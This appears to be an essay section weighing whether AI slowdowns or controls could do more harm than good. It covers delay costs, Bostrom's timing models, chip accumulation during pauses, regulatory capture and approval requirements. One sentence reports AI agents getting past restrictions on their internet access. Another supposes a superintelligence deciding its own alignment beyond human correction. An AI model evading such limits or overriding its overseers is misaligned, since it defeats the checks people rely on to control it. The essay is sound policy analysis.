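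## Could controls leave humanity worse off?

A person can believe that an intelligence explosion is possible and that society would struggle to keep up with it, and still oppose controls. One reason is that restraint might benefit rivals. Even if every country restrained itself equally, controls might achieve nothing, cost lives by delaying cures, make progress more abrupt once they ended, give officials too much power, or restrict the wrong things.

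### Whether a slowdown would achieve anything

Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so he thought a country that forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

This is a strong argument against relying on a permanent worldwide ban, which a single determined country could defeat. It is weaker against a slowdown, because companies sometimes give up an advantage. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead.

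The economist Noah Smith thinks a slowdown is possible but nearly useless. In November 2026, he argued on his blog, Noahpinion, that halving the pace of AI progress would only delay an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He doesn't believe anyone could stop progress completely. He also doesn't think alignment researchers could use the extra time to make an explosion safe, because once one began, the AI would be far ahead of them and would decide its own alignment.

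The value of a few extra years depends on what people could put in place during them. The European Union's AI Act took 64 months from proposal to enforcement. At that pace, a comparable law proposed in January 2027 would be enforced from May 2032. That might be too late for an explosion in 2032, but it would leave about five years to use and correct the law before one in 2037. With Smith's earlier dates, even the slower path would not leave enough time for such a law, but two extra years would be enough for emergency plans, compulsory reporting and many repairs to critical computer systems.

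Even a delay of weeks can be useful. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed security problems during its six-week delay and has begun to train sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, which makes them harder to steal. Outsiders cannot check how much of this work depended on the delay.

Smith's calculation also covers only a slower approach to the threshold. A mandatory wait between generations of AI would still apply after the threshold, so it would slow the explosion itself. His argument is more convincing if the rule would not bind every developer with a comparable model.

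Smith's second argument is that steady progress may be as dangerous as an intelligence explosion. In three years, he says, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years at the current pace. Its effects could be sudden even without an explosion, because technologies often spread slowly until they are useful enough to adopt, and then quickly transform one industry after another.

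In another Noahpinion post, Smith observed that people still live much as they did before AI's recent progress, and that this progress has not significantly disrupted employment. Both posts can be right if most industries have not yet reached the point where AI is worth adopting. But if steady progress is dangerous too, there is reason to build defences whether or not an explosion comes, and most of them would be the same in either case. Speed would still matter, because faster progress would leave less time to put them in place.

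### The people who die during a delay

The strongest moral argument against delay is that advanced AI might save people who will otherwise die soon. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is fatal without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day. He thinks superintelligence might cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so people who could have been treated would die during a delay.

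On the extreme assumption that superintelligence would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would result in about 62 million deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points. A cut from 10% to 9.2%, for example, would be enough.

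| Delay and assumptions | Lives lost to the delay | Lives lost in a catastrophe | Fall in risk needed to offset the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, counting people alive today | 7 million | 8.2 billion | 0.09 percentage points |
| One year, counting people alive today | 62 million | 8.2 billion | 0.76 percentage points |
| One year, if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 8.2 billion | 0.08 percentage points |
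| One year, counting 800 billion future people as well | 62 million | 808 billion | 0.008 percentage points |

If losing control of AI would kill only half of humanity, the required reductions in the first three rows would double. Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe to within a percentage point, so the table can't be used to decide whether a particular delay is worthwhile. But it does show that even a small improvement in safety could justify a delay, though a delay that didn't improve safety could do great harm.

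Bostrom's own results look much less favourable to caution. He compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, although few people who want controls want to wait forever. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 years with it, if their risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is more than 40 years.

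In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. The table gives some of his results. If the risk falls by 50% a year, a risk of 20% becomes 10% after one year and 5% after two.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
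| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If the risk falls very quickly, people don't have to wait long, and if it barely falls, they gain little by waiting.

The formula behind these numbers is t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]. Here p is the initial risk, s is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, and m₁ is the death rate afterwards. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which gives an average of 40 years left to live if the death rate never changes. But 62 million deaths a year is only 0.76% of the world's population, because much of the population is young. His model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three.

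When the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a best delay of eight months, but with the actual death rate it gives about 11 years. The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best delay would still be years instead of months.

Bostrom also considers factors that would lengthen or shorten the delay. If people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait, the eight-month delay lengthens to 2.6 years. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and would generally benefit from an earlier launch, so giving them priority shortens the delay. A medical breakthrough that did not require superintelligence could make a much longer wait worthwhile.

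He sums up the models' practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he does not draw a policy recommendation from them. Developers would move quickly until they could build artificial general intelligence, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that point, because researchers could study the real system instead of guessing what it would be like.

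A pause at the last moment requires someone with the power to impose it, and by then it would be too late to start writing the necessary law. Bostrom's argument against slowing down early is therefore also a reason to prepare the means to slow down later.

Many controls would delay medical progress little or not at all. Companies can report on their research and host embedded evaluators while they keep working. If controls required a wait between generations of models, doctors and biologists could keep using the existing ones. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist hoping to treat diseases that had affected his family, says he joined the AI field to advance medicine. But he also argues that the probability of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI.

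### Counting future generations

Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately counts only people who already exist. His earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), also considers what is lost by delaying technology, but counts everyone who might ever live. Bostrom now summarises the 2003 paper as arguing that even a very long delay can be best in theory if it lowers the risk of human extinction.

The last row of the first table shows why. If extinction would also prevent 800 billion future lives, about a hundred times the present population, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay drops from roughly 1 in 130 to 1 in 13,000. With an even larger future population, a smaller reduction would be enough.

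This does not justify every delay. Suppose nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and aligned superintelligence would remove them. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to reduce the extinction risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points, however many future people one counts. Someone who cares mainly about future generations has to compare one extinction risk with another, and the deaths during the delay hardly affect the result.

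### Chips that accumulate during a pause

If governments paused the training of more capable models but factories kept making chips, developers would have far more computing power when the pause ended. Bostrom warns that progress might then be explosive, and more dangerous than if AI had advanced steadily. Society would also have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until people could run dangerous models on home computers, which no government could supervise.

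The size of the jump would depend on how long the pause lasted and what it covered. Suppose that each year the stock of chips normally grows 2.5-fold and software becomes three times as efficient. The table shows how much effective computing power would grow during the pause. A value of 6.3 means that when the pause ended, developers would immediately have 6.3 times as much.

| Length of pause | Chips and software both keep improving | Only the stock of chips grows | Software improves, and chip growth is limited to 20% a year | Software stops, and chip growth is limited to 20% a year |
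|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 days | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.04 |
| 1 year | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 56 | 6.3 | 13 | 1.4 |

Accumulated hardware is therefore a serious objection to a long pause that covers only training, but a weak one to a wait of 60 to 90 days. The objection is also weaker if companies respond to a pause by ordering fewer chips. New factories and data centres take years to build, so developers who had not invested during the pause could not catch up as soon as it ended.

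Limits on chips prevent only part of the jump. In a two-year pause with tight limits on chips but none on software research, effective computing power would still grow 13-fold. To prevent the rest, officials would also have to restrict research on better algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a data centre. Chip limits would also make AI more expensive for hospitals, scientists and other users.

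The danger is that several years of progress could arrive within weeks, even if AI were no more capable at the end of the pause than it would have been without one. Governments could reduce this danger by lifting the restrictions in stages, for example by letting developers double the size of their training runs every few months and testing the models at each stage. But as soon as the first stage began, developers would press governments to lift the rest, and a country that released all its chips at once could overtake the others.

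### Who controls the regulator

Chan and colleagues warn that an agency with the power to halt AI research could use it to favour one company. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects more broadly to Amodei's proposed law. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

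Le Pogam also expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and shut out newcomers. He co-founded an AI video company, so he has an interest in lighter regulation, but the incumbents' interests deserve the same suspicion. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and published its proposals for limits on the industry 11 days later. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, UA.News reports.

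Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. A licence that costs $50 million a year takes less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $60 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. Exempting small companies helps, though a company that has just outgrown the exemption would face the whole cost. A waiting period has nearly the opposite effect to a licence fee, because it delays the developer with the most capable new model and gives its competitors time to catch up.

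A government might also want powerful AI for itself. Bostrom warns that a pause that exempted national security would move research from civilian companies to the military, reducing public oversight and increasing the danger of a coup. Strict enforcement could require surveillance that outlasts its original purpose.

The risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. If a leading company used some of its lead for safety work, as Bostrom describes, the government would need no new powers, and the pause would end when competitors caught up. A national moratorium could last longer but would be easier for a government to exploit. An international ban without military exemptions would reduce that danger, but no country would be free to show that the ban was a mistake.

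A law can make abuse of the controls harder. It could let the agency stop research but not direct it or take possession of models. An order might lapse after 14 days unless a court renewed it. The law could also apply the same published thresholds to government projects. If the agency halted one developer and ignored another above the same threshold, the first could prove this in court. These safeguards would be much weaker in a country whose leader already controlled the courts.

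Without a regulator, companies would keep making the decisions. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date for its next model or can confirm when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month to investors in October, a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. People who distrust officials have to decide whether they trust executives more. They could also divide power among companies, independent evaluators, an agency and the courts.

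### Rules that aim at the wrong thing

Legislators who act early have to guess what will be dangerous, as the drafters of the European Union's AI Act did before ChatGPT appeared. Limits based on computing power also go out of date. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train will take 10²⁵ in about two years. At ten times that pace, the same reduction would take about 11 weeks.

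Luuk thinks intelligence would be the wrong thing to limit even if legislators could measure it. In a fast explosion, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence as quickly as the system improved itself. In a slow explosion, people would have time to restrict what the system could do and which secrets it could read. He recommends requiring separate approval for dangerous actions, such as changes to critical infrastructure.

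Such approvals have the largest effect on the fastest systems. Suppose one system needs 100 days to solve a problem and another needs ten. If both must wait 20 days for approvals, the second is four times as fast instead of ten. In Luuk's simulation of a digital setting, compulsory approvals cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The simulation assumes that agents cannot evade the approvals, but OpenAI's agents have already got past restrictions on their internet access. Limits on access are therefore useful alongside limits on self-improvement, but they are a poor replacement for them.

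Bostrom fears that if a pause came too early, people would decide it had been pointless and refuse another one when it mattered. People who warn of a catastrophe could also lose credibility if nobody heeds them and none follows. A badly designed law might keep safety staff busy with paperwork while the danger grew.

A worked example shows how lost trust can change the right decision. Suppose that a full halt to research costs 1 unit and prevents an explosion that would cost 100. A short hold costs 0.1 and prevents half the harm. If the warning proves false, the halt makes people 10 percentage points less likely to obey the next real warning, and the hold makes them 1 point less likely. There is a 50% chance that a real warning comes later. The expected costs are as follows:

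| Response | If the warning has a 5% chance of being real | If it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Short hold | 3.1 | 10.5 |
| Full halt | 5.8 | 5.0 |

If lost trust did not matter, a full halt would be the best response whether the evidence was weak or stronger. When lost trust is included and the evidence is weak, a short hold is best and a full halt is worse than doing nothing. When the evidence is stronger, a full halt is best because acting too late would do more harm than losing trust. These numbers are invented, but they support starting with small measures and taking stronger ones as the evidence improves.

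Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in a model where nobody knows at first whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 99% or somewhere in between. Researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. The best plan bases the launch date on the test results, allowing an early launch after repeated successes and a longer delay after failures. But the tests in his model are crude and usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

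Legislators can amend a rule that proves too strict, but they may be unable to undo the effects of an intelligence explosion they failed to restrain. However, strict rules can also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that people might keep postponing superintelligence, each time meaning to wait only a little longer. A restriction that expired after a year unless legislators renewed it would make this less likely, although it would also tempt developers to wait for it to lapse.
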